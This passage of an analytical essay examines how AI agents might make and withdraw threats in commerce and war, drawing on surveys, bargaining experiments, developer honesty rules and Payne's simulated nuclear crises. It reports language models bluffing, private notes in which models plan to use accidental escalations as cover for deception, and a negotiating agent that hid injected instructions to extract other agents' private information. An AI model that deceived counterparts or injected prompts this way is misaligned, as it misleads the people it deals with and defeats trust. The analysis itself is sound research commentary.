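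The other explanation is that the computer gives politicians a better excuse for giving in. An MP who had to tell voters why Britain abandoned Estonia could point to an unprecedented automatic launch system, which sounds better than yielding to an ordinary threat. Similarly, the head of the Danish rival may find it easier to tell her board that she gave in to software nobody could argue with than that a competitor's managers had frightened her.

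Schwartz and Horowitz did not test either explanation. Another possibility is that the MPs, having read both versions, felt they ought to answer them differently, but then their estimates of q would probably have differed too.

The public's answers in the 2023 survey are also puzzling because automation raised the perceived chance of an accidental launch, when NATO had respected the line, by about as much as it raised the perceived chance of a launch after NATO crossed it. A target has less reason to concede if the harm may come anyway, although Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that fear of accidents may help the threatener by making the target more anxious to back down. Suppose the Danish advertisements might run by mistake, with probability a, even after the rival has left. Conceding then costs the rival 4 + 10a and refusing costs it 10q, so it should concede only if q − a is above 0.4.

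In the 2023 survey, automation left that difference roughly unchanged, but strong opposition to crossing the line almost doubled. Perhaps respondents thought that Russia would switch the system off once NATO gave in. Or perhaps the idea of a computer with nuclear weapons frightened them, in which case part of the effect had nothing to do with how reliably the computer would carry out the threat.

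### From Estonia to Denmark

The respondents faced only a hypothetical choice between abandoning Estonia and risking a nuclear attack, and the stakes were far higher than in almost any commercial dispute. A firm that loses 10 usually survives, so its managers have less reason to back down just because the odds are unclear.

The scenario also removed the problem of verification, because intelligence agencies had confirmed the order and the system. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, an essay for a wider audience, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) concede that a real state would find it very hard to prove that it had automated a threat. It would not share the system's source code, for fear that an enemy might find a weakness in it. If automated threats work better, a state also has a reason to claim falsely that it has automated its own. They think such a claim could still have some effect if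 the target found it reasonably plausible, for example because the threatener was losing a war or was an autocrat who distrusted his army. They describe the effects they found as "meaningful but modest".

The MPs doubted that the computer would launch even when they knew it was switched on. They gave it a 39% chance of using a nuclear weapon, whereas an agent strictly bound to its instruction should have a q near 1. They may have expected an override, which their version of the scenario did not rule out, or a malfunction. If a firm binds its agent to carry out threats, its targets may be just as sceptical.

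The surveys compared a computer with a leader who was free to change his mind, but did not include a human officer under standing orders to launch. They therefore cannot separate the effect of the machine from the effect of the binding order, which a human could also have received.

### Perimeter

The closest historical case is Perimeter, also called Dead Hand, a Cold War Soviet system that may still be active in some form. According to Schwartz and Horowitz, once someone activated it, it monitored radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one, it checked whether the communications link to the Soviet leadership still worked. If not, it transferred launch authority to a lower-ranking officer in a protected bunker.

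So a human would still have made the final decision, although Leskelä's essay presumed that sensor readings alone could trigger the system. That left the usual credibility problem in an extreme form. With his country already hit and its leaders probably dead, the officer in the bunker would have gained nothing by launching. He might have launched anyway, out of anger or discipline, but an enemy could not be certain of that.

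Human discretion can also prevent a disaster. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system falsely reported an American nuclear strike. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged the warning to be a computer error and did not pass it up the chain of command. Keeping somebody like Petrov in the system reduces the risk of an accident, but it also gives the enemy some reason to hope that a real threat will not be carried out.

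A secret system like Perimeter can still retaliate, and it may make a government less anxious to fire first on an uncertain warning. But as Leskelä noted, the secrecy apparently removed much of its deterrent effect. Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove* satirizes this problem with a Soviet doomsday machine that goes off a few days before its owners had planned to announce it.

Perimeter also provides no evidence that automated threats can win concessions. Schwartz and Horowitz call it a fundamentally defensive system, meant to guarantee retaliation even if an American first strike killed the Soviet leadership. They used surveys partly because there is so little historical data on automated nuclear coercion.

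### Bargaining with machines for money

Laboratory and online experiments use small but real stakes. A common experiment is the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the responder rejects it, neither player gets anything. The possibility of rejection works much like a threat, because rejecting a low offer costs both players money. If people expect a machine to reject low offers more reliably than a human, they should offer it more.

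People offered less when ChatGPT would decide whether to accept in an experiment reported in *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* (Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues, 2025). The 2,905 participants played several games in which ChatGPT sometimes decided on behalf of another participant, who kept the winnings. The average offer was 4.81 when the human responder decided and 4.53 when ChatGPT did. Participants also said they cared less about equality when the AI was deciding. But the researchers had not committed ChatGPT to rejecting low offers, so the proposers had no particular reason to fear rejection.

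People do not seem to consider a machine's rejection illegitimate. In *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026), participants judged it no less appropriate for a language model to reject an offer on someone's behalf than for a human to do so.

Players labelled as AI also did badly in group bargaining. In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026) put 2,234 people into groups of three to divide 12 points. Any two players could agree on a split and leave the third with nothing. All the players were human, but the screen labelled some of them as AI. In mixed groups, those players earned about 18% less than the others. The gap was almost the same whether the instructions described the AI as independent or as acting for a human. A firm that negotiates through an AI agent may therefore start at a disadvantage, which any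 gain in credibility would first have to offset.

People gave in to a machine more readily when they knew that its behaviour was fixed and had time to learn what it did. The evidence comes from the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, played against a type of program that game theorists call *extortionate*. The program never cooperates in the round after its partner defects, and cooperates only some of the time after its partner cooperates. The partner still earns most by always cooperating, but in the strongest version the program then takes three times as much of the gain over mutual defection. (The name is a little misleading, since the partner also ends up better off than under mutual defection.)

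Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014), in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner’s dilemma*, had 60 students play 60 rounds without telling them that their opponent was a computer. The students cooperated in 34.2% of rounds against extortionate programs and in 67.7% against generous ones, which let their partners earn at least as much as they did. The students lost money by withholding cooperation, but the extortionate programs lost more, so the generous programs earned over 18% more than the extortionate ones.

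In *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2016) repeated the experiment with 256 students. They told half the students that their opponent was a fixed computer program, and extended the game to 500 rounds for half of each group. Against students who knew this and played 500 rounds, the extortionate program earned 2.94 points per round and the generous one 2.26. These students' cooperation with the extortionate program rose from 56% in the first 100 rounds to 76% in the last 100. Extortion had no such advantage when the game was short or the students did not know they faced a computer.

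A likely reason is that people gain little by punishing a program, which cannot change its mind and has no intentions to resent. That would help a threatener who uses a bound agent. But the students needed hundreds of rounds to give in, while the Danish rival has only one decision to make. The students also knew that no person would collect the program's winnings, whereas the rival knows who will profit if it leaves Denmark and may want to deny them that profit, even at its own expense.

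Guerra, Lavie and Turrini (2025), in *Information-Signaling in Pre-Trial Bargaining*, found that many people accepted a computer's settlement offers even when these left them no better off than going to court, which people rarely do when a human makes the offer. Some of the 2,041 participants played a buyer with a defective phone who bargained with a robot seller over only 12 rounds. They knew that the robot always acted rationally and learned nothing from earlier rounds.

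In one version, the robot could also commit to paying a large penalty to a research fund if the case went to trial. The commitment suggested that the robot's case was strong, though it didn't force the robot to go to trial, and buyers accepted offers more often when the robot made it. When the robot could have made this commitment and did not, buyers tended to reject even generous offers. If firms one day routinely bind their agents, a threat from an unbound agent may look weaker than it does now.

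A target that also uses an agent may be less willing to yield. In the 2017 paper *Increasing Fairness by Delegating Decisions to Autonomous Agents*, de Melo, Marsella and Gratch offered 145 people only two or three of 20 lottery tickets. Participants who answered directly accepted 53% of the time, compared with 37% for those who had to program an agent beforehand and 38% for those who gave instructions to a human representative. (These averages combine the ultimatum game with a variant in which a rejection costs the proposer nothing.) The effect seems to come from having to decide in advance, whether or not a machine is involved. If the Danish rival has to tell its own agent in May how to answer threats, it may well tell the agent to refuse them.

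## Bluffing and backing down when bargaining is automated

When human managers make the Danish threat and the rival refuses, the managers can usually let the matter drop. The threat may have been a *bluff*, meaning they never intended to run the advertisements, or they may have intended to in May and changed their minds in July. Either way, no advertisements run and both firms stay at 0. If AI agents make bluffing and backing down harder, more refused threats will end in harm.

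### What bluffs and quiet retreats do for bargainers

Bluffing works when enough of the others making the same threat would carry it out. Suppose 100 firms make the Danish threat and 50 of them would carry it out. Then q is 0.5, so a target that cannot tell which firms are bluffing concedes, and each bluffer gains 4 without committing itself to anything. If more than 60 of the 100 were bluffing, targets would do better to refuse, and the firms that meant their threats would have to pay for their campaigns.

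A refused bluff harms nobody, but the bluffer needs a way to back down without looking ridiculous. Bargainers often prepare one by wording their threats vaguely. In January 1991 President George H. W. Bush warned Saddam Hussein that Iraq would "pay a terrible price" if it used chemical or biological weapons or destroyed Kuwait's oil fields. He did not name the price, and it was easy to read the warning as a nuclear threat. Brent Scowcroft, his national security adviser, later wrote that Bush had already ruled out nuclear weapons, and that the administration deliberately made no nuclear threats because it is bad practice to threaten something you have no intention of doing. In public, though, the administration left the matter ambiguous. Iraqi troops did set fire to hundreds of oil wells, but because Bush had not said what he would do, nobody could show that he had failed to carry out his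 threat.

A threat can also lapse. The firm's deadline of 30 June passes, the managers say they are reviewing their options, and by September nobody mentions Denmark any more. The rival has no reason to remind them. If letting the threat lapse would be too embarrassing, the threatener can make a concession and disguise it, as the American government did to end the Cuban missile crisis.

### The secret missile trade of 1962

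In October 1962 an American spy plane photographed Soviet missile sites under construction in Cuba. President Kennedy demanded on television that the Soviet Union remove the missiles, ordered a naval blockade and had his forces prepare to attack. On 26 October the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, privately offered to withdraw the missiles if the United States promised not to invade Cuba. The next day he publicly demanded that the Americans also remove their Jupiter missiles from Turkey.

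Kennedy thought the Jupiters had little military value, and he told his advisers that most people would consider the swap fair. But a public swap would have looked like abandoning a NATO ally under pressure, ten days before congressional elections. So that evening his brother Robert, the attorney general, told the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, that the Jupiters would leave Turkey within four or five months, provided the Soviets never called this part of a deal. In public, Kennedy promised only not to invade Cuba. Khrushchev announced the withdrawal of the Soviet missiles on 28 October.

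Two days later Robert Kennedy handed back a letter from Khrushchev that put in writing the American promise to remove the missiles from Turkey, because he could not risk the letter someday becoming public. Only a handful of the president's advisers knew about the trade, and Vice President Johnson did not. Administration officials told Congress in 1963 that there had been no deal. The last Jupiters left Turkey that April, and Americans who had taken part confirmed the bargain only in the late 1980s.

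The trade made it easier for Khrushchev to comply because he got something in return, and secrecy made the concession easier for Kennedy. The trade also depended on Khrushchev's silence, which he kept even though talking would have made him look better at home.

Kennedy let another plan lapse during the same crisis. He and his advisers had agreed on 23 October that if the Soviets shot down a reconnaissance plane, American aircraft would destroy the anti-aircraft site responsible. On 27 October, local Soviet commanders shot down a U-2 over Cuba without Moscow's approval, killing its pilot, and Kennedy decided to wait. A delegate faithful to the plan of 23 October would have bombed the site. Kennedy could drop the plan easily because few people besides his advisers knew about it.

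### Audience costs

His demand that the missiles leave Cuba was different, because he had made it in front of the whole country. In 1994 Fearon introduced the term *audience cost* for what a leader loses at home by threatening in public and then backing down. It works like the penalty P for retreating in the Danish example. In Fearon's model this cost grows as the crisis goes on, until neither side is willing to retreat. A leader whose public punishes retreat severely is therefore easier to believe, and Fearon expected this to favour democracies.

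Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard objected in their 2011 article *The Cost of Empty Threats* that the mechanism seldom operates, mainly because leaders see the risk of committing themselves and avoid making clear threats. They also argued that voters care more about whether a policy is good than whether it matches what the leader said earlier, and that autocrats who are threatened may not expect voters to punish a leader for backing down.

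Survey evidence supports part of each view. In one experiment, 1,001 Americans read about a fictional president who warned North Korea against a chemical attack and, when it attacked anyway, retaliated with either conventional or nuclear weapons. Respondents approved of him less if he had explicitly threatened nuclear weapons and then used only conventional ones. If he had only hinted at nuclear weapons, using conventional ones did not measurably lower his approval, but using nuclear ones lowered it considerably. So leaders face audience costs when they don't carry out clear threats, and they can avoid those costs by being vague, but vagueness also gives the target less reason to believe them.

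The Jupiter trade does not settle the argument. Kennedy clearly expected political damage if the trade became public, as Fearon would predict. But voters might have punished him for giving up an ally's missiles even if he had never made a threat, which would fit Snyder and Borghard better.

### The case that automation removes the exits

If an AI agent does the Danish job, the managers have to write down what it should do, so they cannot leave the threat vague. A log records their orders and everything the agent sends, so they cannot deny any of it later. The agent can act within seconds of a refusal, before anyone has second thoughts. If its developer has trained it not to lie, it cannot bluff, so it only makes threats it expects to execute. If all this is right, agents will end up in an advertising campaign after a refusal that would have led only to an awkward silence between human managers.

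The premise about lying deserves the closest look because the largest developers publish rules on the subject, and the rules differ.

### Whether an AI agent may bluff

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which describes the values and behaviour the company wants from its Claude models, fits the premise well. Claude should "basically never directly lie or actively deceive anyone" it interacts with. In negotiations, Anthropic wants Claude to be honest and considerate towards the other side without representing that side's interests. The company wants honesty to work almost like an absolute constraint on Claude, although it is not one.

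Claude may keep things to itself, and it may say false things when both speakers know that it isn't speaking sincerely, as in a persuasive essay that a user has asked for. That exception might cover a game of poker, but it can hardly cover the Danish threat, which works only if the rival takes it as sincere. Claude also could not send Bush's letter if it knew what Bush had privately decided, because Anthropic counts misleading implications as deception. The same loose wording would be honest if the managers had not made up their minds.

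These rules apply only to what Claude itself asserts. If a manager wants help with a bluff she will send under her own name, Anthropic wants Claude to judge the request by the harm it could do.

OpenAI leaves more to the customer. Under the October 2025 edition of its rules for its models, the *Model Spec* (2025), a model should by default not mislead anyone, including third parties, by making false statements or leaving out something important. But customers can override this default with an explicit instruction. An order to announce a campaign that the firm doesn't intend to run would be explicit enough, but an order to get the rival out of Denmark by whatever means would not. The model might still refuse the explicit order for other reasons, such as the law. OpenAI adds that customers who use its models to mislead people may be breaking its usage policies.

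OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) defends this arrangement by arguing that an explicit instruction keeps the departure from truthfulness transparent. The departure is transparent to the customer who gives the instruction but not to the rival, who never sees it.

OpenAI rewrote its Model Spec on 29 October 2026 around five values, one of which is honesty and transparency. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* describes an example in which a user tells ChatGPT to get a $150 airline fee waived by any means, and the airline says it makes exceptions only for bereaved passengers. ChatGPT has to admit failure and ask whether the user will pay, rather than invent a death in the family. That would have been the right answer under the old rules too, since the user never explicitly told it to lie. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared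 the two editions and found that users can still explicitly override principles at the rank honesty held in 2025. If honesty has kept that rank, a firm can still order an OpenAI model to bluff.

Both companies admit that their models do not always behave as described, and researchers have caught current models bluffing in experiments. A firm that dislikes both sets of rules can retrain a model with published weights. The premise therefore holds for only some agents, and the rival may not know which kind it is dealing with.

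### Honest threats can still be withdrawn

Even a perfectly honest agent can back down from a threat, because honesty concerns what the agent believes when it speaks. If the managers order the campaign in May, the agent can truthfully announce it, and the announcement doesn't become a lie if they cancel the campaign in July.

Both developers also make their models fairly easy to stop. Under the 2025 rules, an OpenAI model drops an instruction when a later one of the same rank contradicts it. A firm could put the order to carry out a threat in the developer's message, which outranks the user's. A manager typing as an ordinary user could not then cancel it, but whoever controls the developer's message still could. Under the 2026 edition, models should support attempts to correct them or shut them down, according to Mowshowitz. Anthropic wants Claude not to undermine people with the proper authority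 who tell it to stop. An agent built on either company's models, used as intended, is therefore closer to being faithful to current wishes than to the original instruction.

Honesty weakens an agent's threat to run a campaign if the agent expects its managers to cancel it. The agent can say only that it has orders to run the campaign and that its client may change them, not that the campaign will certainly run, and this would deter few rivals.

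Staying silent doesn't always avoid this problem either. An honest agent that is bound has every reason to say so, because the rival would then concede. A rival that knows the agent is honest can therefore take its silence as a sign that it isn't bound. Similarly, the phone buyers in the experiment by Guerra and colleagues rejected offers from a robot that could have committed itself and had not. To avoid revealing anything, firms would have to tell their agents never to discuss their orders, whatever the orders are. Under OpenAI's 2025 rules, for example, a model with a confidential instruction never to use the word "delve" should refuse to say whether its instructions contain that word, and it should give the same refusal if they don't.

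Honesty also makes it harder to disguise concessions. An honest agent could have arranged the Jupiter trade and declined to comment, but it could not have told Congress there was no deal.

### What would-be bluffers do instead

Whether honest agents lead to more executed threats depends on the firms that would otherwise have bluffed. In the earlier example, 50 of the 100 firms mean their threats. We now also assume that one target in ten refuses whether or not it believes the threat.

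| What the 50 would-be bluffers do | Threats made | Refusals | Campaigns run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bluff | 100 | 10 | 5 |
| Stay silent, because their agents will not bluff | 50 | 5 | 5 |
| Bind their agents and threaten in earnest | 100 | 10 | 10 |

If the would-be bluffers stay silent, honesty adds no harm and spares 50 targets a threat. But they would earn more by making binding threats. A bluff earns a firm 4 with probability 0.9, or 3.6 on average. A binding threat earns 3.4 on average, because the firm loses 2 in the one case in ten where the target refuses. Silence earns 0. With these payoffs, a binding threat beats silence as long as fewer than two thirds of targets refuse. So if firms can easily bind their agents, preventing bluffs lowers each would-be bluffer's average payoff by only 0.2 and doubles the number of campaigns.

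The one-in-ten figure is invented, and the calculation leaves out legal trouble, conscience and the difficulty of binding an agent. Still, it suggests that rules against bluffing are safest for agents whose principals can also call them off.

### Vague orders, private logs and fast replies

The other premises are weaker. A prepaid booking needs an exact trigger, as older negotiating software did, but managers can tell a modern language model to put some pressure on the rival, and it can write a message as vague as Bush's. The firm needs exact instructions mainly if it wants to show them to the rival, whose lawyers couldn't tell from an order to apply "some pressure" what the model would do. Firms may give up vagueness to be believed, as leaders sometimes do, but automation does not force them to.

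Logs are a more serious problem. Robert Kennedy could hand back a letter, but a firm cannot easily erase a server log, and a court may order the firm to produce it. Still, a written record creates audience costs only if the audience reads it. President Kennedy secretly taped many of the meetings at which his advisers discussed the Jupiters, and the tapes did him no political harm because they stayed private for years after his death. Companies often keep their concessions private too, by signing confidential settlements. The Danish firm would lose this protection if it tried to make its threat more believable by publishing its agent's instructions, because every shareholder could then see it back down.

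The worry about speed predates today's agents. In its 2020 study *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, the American research organisation RAND reported on a wargame in which the players' forces included autonomous systems. The speed of those systems led to unintended escalation. Players also changed how much autonomy their systems had to signal resolve, which is roughly what a firm does when it lets a rival see that its agent is bound.

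RAND's researchers also concluded that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding deterrence signals, especially signals of de-escalation. They made this prediction before language models could negotiate, and it now looks too general. An agent that can read a supplier's hints about payment terms can probably recognise an offer to de-escalate. The finding about speed has held up better, since agents have become faster.

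In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz (2026) lists speed and the loss of points at which a human could halt an escalation among the ways AI might make nuclear war more likely. But he notes that these dangers might also make governments more careful about where they use AI, and that there is too little evidence so far to say which will happen.

In commerce, the principal usually sets the pace. If a campaign starts on 1 July, the firm does not need to decide within seconds of a refusal, and waiting two days would cost it almost nothing. The danger is greater when two automated systems respond to each other's moves, as in some kinds of trading and pricing, because a firm that pauses there may lose money.

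Speed can even help people back down. The Kennedys needed a trusted messenger and an evening meeting to arrange their trade, when war was possibly a day or two away. Two agents could privately try fifty face-saving settlements before either firm announced anything. If the rival gave up something small in Denmark, worth 1 to each side, the firm would end up at +1 and the rival at −1. Both would prefer this to the threat being carried out, which would leave the firm at −2 and the rival at −10. The firm would have to authorize its agent to accept less than it demanded, and the rival would have to believe that the firm would demand nothing more.

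### Blaming the agent

Automation also gives the firm a way to back down that human managers seldom have. The firm can announce that its agent misread its instructions, apologise, and cancel the campaign. Governments have long disowned envoys in this way, but software is easier to blame because an envoy can protest and people readily believe that software makes mistakes.

The excuse works better for threats than for promises. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for what its chatbot had told a customer about refunds, although the airline tried to disown it. That customer wanted the refund, but the Danish rival wants the threat to go away, so it has no reason to question an excuse that achieves this. If the rival gives in instead, its managers may similarly find it less embarrassing to yield to a machine than to a competitor.

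A firm can't often blame a malfunction when it withdraws a threat. After the second or third "malfunction", targets would start refusing to give in and wait for the apology. The log may also record that the agent followed its managers' instructions exactly. If the rival asked the agent about it, an honest agent could not back up the false story, so a human would have to tell the lie.

### Designs that leave a way out

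Retreat after a refusal depends mostly on whether somebody can still cancel. Honesty, logging and speed make it more awkward without preventing it.

| Design choice | Can the firm bluff? | Can the firm withdraw after a refusal? |
|---|---|---|
| Prepaid campaign that only the rival's departure cancels | No | No |
| Agent that ignores later orders, with no other way to stop it | No | No |
| Exact instructions that the rival or the public can read | Only with a hidden override | Yes, at a cost to its reputation |
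| Agent that may not lie but obeys later orders | No | Yes |
| Private instructions, with authority to settle for less | Yes, if the agent may mislead | Yes, often unnoticed |
| Waiting period between refusal and execution | Yes, if the agent may mislead | Yes |

The firm loses some credibility if the rival finds out about any of these exits. A rival that has heard about the two-day wait may refuse and see whether the managers call the campaign off.

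## How current AI agents threaten, bluff and concede

A rival that refuses the Danish demand wants to know what the firm's agent will do next if no manager steps in. Some evidence comes from simulations in which language models threaten each other and from markets in which they haggle over real goods.

The largest collection of threats comes from simulated nuclear crises. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for 21 games and 329 turns in total.

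### The rules of the crisis game

In each turn, a model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's next move. It then publicly signalled what it would do and privately chose an action, which could differ from the signal. Both sides chose at the same time, and neither saw the other's new signal until the following turn. They had 30 options, ranging from complete surrender, through protests, sanctions and conventional war, to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. Payne gave each option a number between −95 and 1,000 to measure the gap between signal and action, but the models saw only descriptions of the options.

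The scoring rewarded escalation. Each turn, territory moved towards the side that had chosen the more escalatory action, and a side that got far enough ahead won outright. Fighting wore down both armies, but a side could still easily gain by carrying out a threat, whereas the firm in the Danish case loses 2 by doing so. Under the narrow definition of a threat, much of what the models announced was therefore a warning or hard bargaining.

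The models also had no principal, because the prompts told each one that it was the head of state. The games can show what a model does when it makes the final decision, but not whether it would act on instructions a principal gave it months earlier.

### Signals and actions

Payne counted an action as matching its signal if the two were within 50 points of each other on the ladder.

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
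|---|---|---|---|
| Did roughly what it had announced | 71.7% | 75.3% | 50.0% |
| Did more than it had announced | 17.8% | 9.9% | 24.2% |
| Did less than it had announced | 10.5% | 14.8% | 25.8% |

The last row includes both bluffs and retreats. q looks high on these numbers, since even Gemini did at least roughly what it had announced in about three quarters of its turns.

But the 50-point margin is looser at the bottom of the ladder than at the top. All the non-nuclear escalation options lie between 3 and 100, so a model could announce limited sanctions (20), order artillery exchanges (60) and still count as consistent. Among the nuclear options, a difference of one rung usually counts as a mismatch.

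This affects Payne's finding that Claude's action matched its signal 84% of the time when the action was below 200, but only 27% of the time when it was between 200 and 500. In 70% of cases in the higher range, Claude did more than it had announced. Payne interprets this as cunning, with Claude building trust when little was at stake and exploiting it later. He may be right, but if he used the same margin here, the ladder itself would produce some of the contrast. He also sorted the turns by what Claude did, not by what it had announced, so a turn in which Claude announced a nuclear strike and then sent only tanks would appear in the lowest group. These figures therefore don't show how often Claude carried out a serious threat, which is what a target wants to know.

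One option near the top of the ladder, at 850, is to aim nuclear weapons at the enemy's major cities and demand surrender. Claude reached that level in 64% of its games but never launched the attack. GPT-5.2 reached 850 or higher in 36% of its games and Gemini in 29%. In all 21 games, a model deliberately chose all-out nuclear war only once. Gemini did so in a scenario where it was told that the enemy was about to strike and that only decisive nuclear action would save its own side.

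The threat against cities comes closest in the simulation to the Danish kind, because hardly anybody gains from all-out nuclear war. The models made it often and almost never carried it out. I would still not conclude that q for such a threat is near zero, because making the threat earned territory. Once either side had used a tactical nuclear weapon, which happened in 95% of games, threatening the enemy's cities counted in full towards the score. A model could therefore win by making the threat, whether or not its opponent believed it, and never have to decide whether to carry it out.

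### Threats that the other side defied

Payne also counted 285 explicit conditional threats of the form "if you do this, we will do that". The opponent de-escalated on the next turn after 77 of them (27%). GPT-5.2 made 241 of the threats and Claude made 34, so the result mostly describes how opponents responded to GPT-5.2, although the rate was almost the same for Claude.

The 27% rate can understate how well deterrent threats work. If GPT-5.2 warns an opponent not to use nuclear weapons and the opponent continues its tank offensive without them, the warning may have worked, but it still counts as one of the 208 failures. The rate is also hard to interpret without knowing how often opponents de-escalated when nobody had threatened them. Nuclear moves were no more effective than verbal threats. Opponents de-escalated after 25% of 268 actions at the nuclear level, a category that includes alerts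 and demonstrations. After the actual use of nuclear weapons, the figure was 18% according to Payne's main text and 14% (4 of 28 cases) according to his appendix.

Payne writes that GPT-5.2 consistently failed to back its threats with matching action when defied, but he does not count how many of the 208 threats were carried out. In his example, GPT-5.2 warned Claude that if it advanced further or used nuclear weapons, "we will respond with appropriate measures". Claude was already using nuclear weapons by then, and GPT-5.2 was only hinting that it might use them. Like Bush's "terrible price", the phrase left GPT-5.2 free to do very little. Claude took the warning as a sign of weakness, pressed on and won.

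### What deadlines changed

In the nine games with no deadline except a 40-turn limit, GPT-5.2 lost all four that it played against other models. In the twelve games with deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, it won six out of eight. Its average action rose from 78 to 200 on the ladder, while the averages for Claude and Gemini barely changed.

In the first 18 turns of one deadline game, GPT-5.2 signalled stronger action than it took. On turn 18 it signalled a nuclear threat (350) but chose a conventional assault (80). On turn 19 it signalled a campaign of tactical nuclear strikes (725) and chose the same action. According to the record, Gemini had forecast a purely conventional attack. Payne leaves open whether GPT-5.2 had planned to exploit its reputation or simply changed its behaviour as the end approached.

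If the Danish rival tests a copy of the firm's agent in simulated negotiations, it should therefore include the deadline. With no closing date in the simulations, the rival might estimate q as near 0 for an agent that would run the advertisements as soon as 30 June had passed.

It is unclear how far the result carries over to commerce. The deadline games also had more desperate plots. In one, the model was told that defeat would end its country's independence and that it had to consider all options. Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the stories.

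### Accidents

Whenever a model chose an action at the nuclear level, the simulation had a 5% to 15% chance of replacing it with one up to three rungs higher. Only the side whose action was replaced knew that it was an accident. These accidents happened in 86% of games and caused both of GPT-5.2's all-out nuclear attacks. It had chosen a final warning in one case and, in the other, the tactical strikes of turn 19, which it described as strictly limited to military targets.

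A model could have explained in its next public statement that there had been an accident. Instead, in several of the private notes Payne quotes, the models looked for ways to benefit from the misunderstanding. Gemini planned to exploit having seemed more reckless than it was, and Claude thought an accident might provide cover for a deliberate escalation. Payne chose these notes as illustrations, so they don't show how common such reasoning was. But a firm should not assume that its agent will admit a mistake unless it has told the agent to.

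### Why no model gave ground

Eight of the 30 options were concessions, from a symbolic gesture to complete surrender. In roughly 650 choices, no model picked any of them. The mildest action any model took was returning its forces to their pre-crisis positions, which happened 45 times. Payne suggests that training may have taught the models how to escalate but not how to capitulate, or that they treat any concession as ruinous to their reputation.

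A simpler explanation is that the game gave the models almost no reason to concede. Conceding lost territory, and the scenarios described at length what would happen if the leaders looked weak. In one, backing down would make allies defect. The role descriptions also influenced the models. The prompts described one of the two leaders as unpredictable and fond of dramatic gestures, and some of the reasoning that sounds like a madman's strategy comes from models playing him. Payne answers that each model kept its own style whichever leader it played. That is good evidence that the models really differ, but it doesn't show that any of them would refuse to concede with different prompts.

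A model that never concedes can still back down from its own threats. The firm's agent backs down by not running the campaign, which gives the rival nothing, and the models in the simulation often did less than they had announced. A target can only back down by giving something up, and the models were stubborn in that role. If the Danish rival used an agent like these, it might refuse even when q was well above 0.4.

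Payne also argues that credibility on both sides can speed up a conflict. Two copies of Claude that rated each other as highly credible reached the nuclear level on turn 4, and their game was over by turn 7. Two copies of GPT-5.2 also rated each other as highly credible, but played for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling. It is hard to learn anything about credibility from one game per pairing.

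Payne says 21 games are too few for firm statistics. He had no human players for comparison, but he cites a 2024 study by Max Lamparth and colleagues in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. Newer models have since replaced all three he tested.

### Haggling over chairs and leases

Commercial experiments have much larger samples but hardly any threats. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in which 278 people wrote instructions for AI agents. The agents then held 180,098 negotiations with each other, over things such as a lease, an employment contract and the price of a chair. Another language model scored each set of instructions from 0 to 100 for warmth and for dominance, meaning assertiveness and pushing for one's own interests.

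Dominant agents got better terms when they reached a deal, but they tended to end up with no deal. Warm agents, which asked more questions and said thank you more often, got worse terms but earned more overall because they made more deals.

A failed negotiation is the closest thing in this competition to an executed threat. An agent says a price is final, the other side refuses it, and both lose the deal. But talks also fail when two agents cannot find a price that suits both, and the count of failed negotiations doesn't distinguish between these cases. At most, it shows that instructions to be tough can lead to outcomes that are bad for both sides, even if nobody ordered the agent to harm anyone.

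Some agents won by tricking their opponents. According to Clubic, one of the most effective hid instructions in its messages that made other agents disclose private information. This trick could expose a bluff by revealing that the managers had never approved the campaign. But an agent that really was bound to carry out its threat might benefit from being tricked. Its rival would have uncovered the order for itself, and might trust it more than anything the firm chose to show, at least until firms learned to plant false orders.

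### Snowboards and books

In December 2025, Anthropic let Claude agents trade the belongings of 69 employees. Each agent got its instructions from a short interview and then bargained without further contact with its owner, an arrangement Anthropic does not recommend for real use (Anthropic, *Project Deal*, 2026). The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, including one in which an agent bought its owner the same snowboard he already had.

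Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel. In two of the runs, it randomly assigned each employee either Opus 4.5, then its strongest model, or the much smaller Haiku 4.5. For items that Opus sold in one of these runs and Haiku sold in the other, Opus got $3.64 more on average, in a market where the median price was $12. Haiku sold a broken folding bike for $38, and Opus sold it to the same buyer for $65. Employees rated both models' deals as equally fair.

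Instructions to bargain aggressively made no clear difference to prices. Sellers who gave them got about $6 more per item, but they had also set asking prices about $26 higher. Once Anthropic accounted for this, the effect was not statistically significant. Buyers who gave such instructions didn't pay less. This is weaker evidence than the comparison of models, because the employees chose their own instructions, and those who asked for aggressive bargaining may differ from their colleagues in other ways.

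Anthropic then ran a more controlled experiment, in which employees in six offices sent agents to swap books for them. Its *Project Swap* (2026) reports that the company repeated each market dozens of times with different models and instructions, and that the model again affected the bargaining results more than the instructions did. According to Clubic, half of the agents were told to be ruthless, while the other half also had to try to make sure that everyone went home with a book. On the score Clubic reports, which is based on how highly Claude ranked the books for each person, ruthless agents did 0.02 better than cooperative ones, and Opus did 0.12 better than Haiku.

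Clubic also mentions that the cooperative agents were twice as likely to accept a lower-ranked book. So the instructions greatly changed how often an agent gave way, even though they hardly changed its average gain. For threats, how often an agent gives way matters more. A firm that wants to know whether its agent will run the advertisements after a refusal learns little from the finding that a stronger model sells bicycles for more.

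### Measuring follow-through

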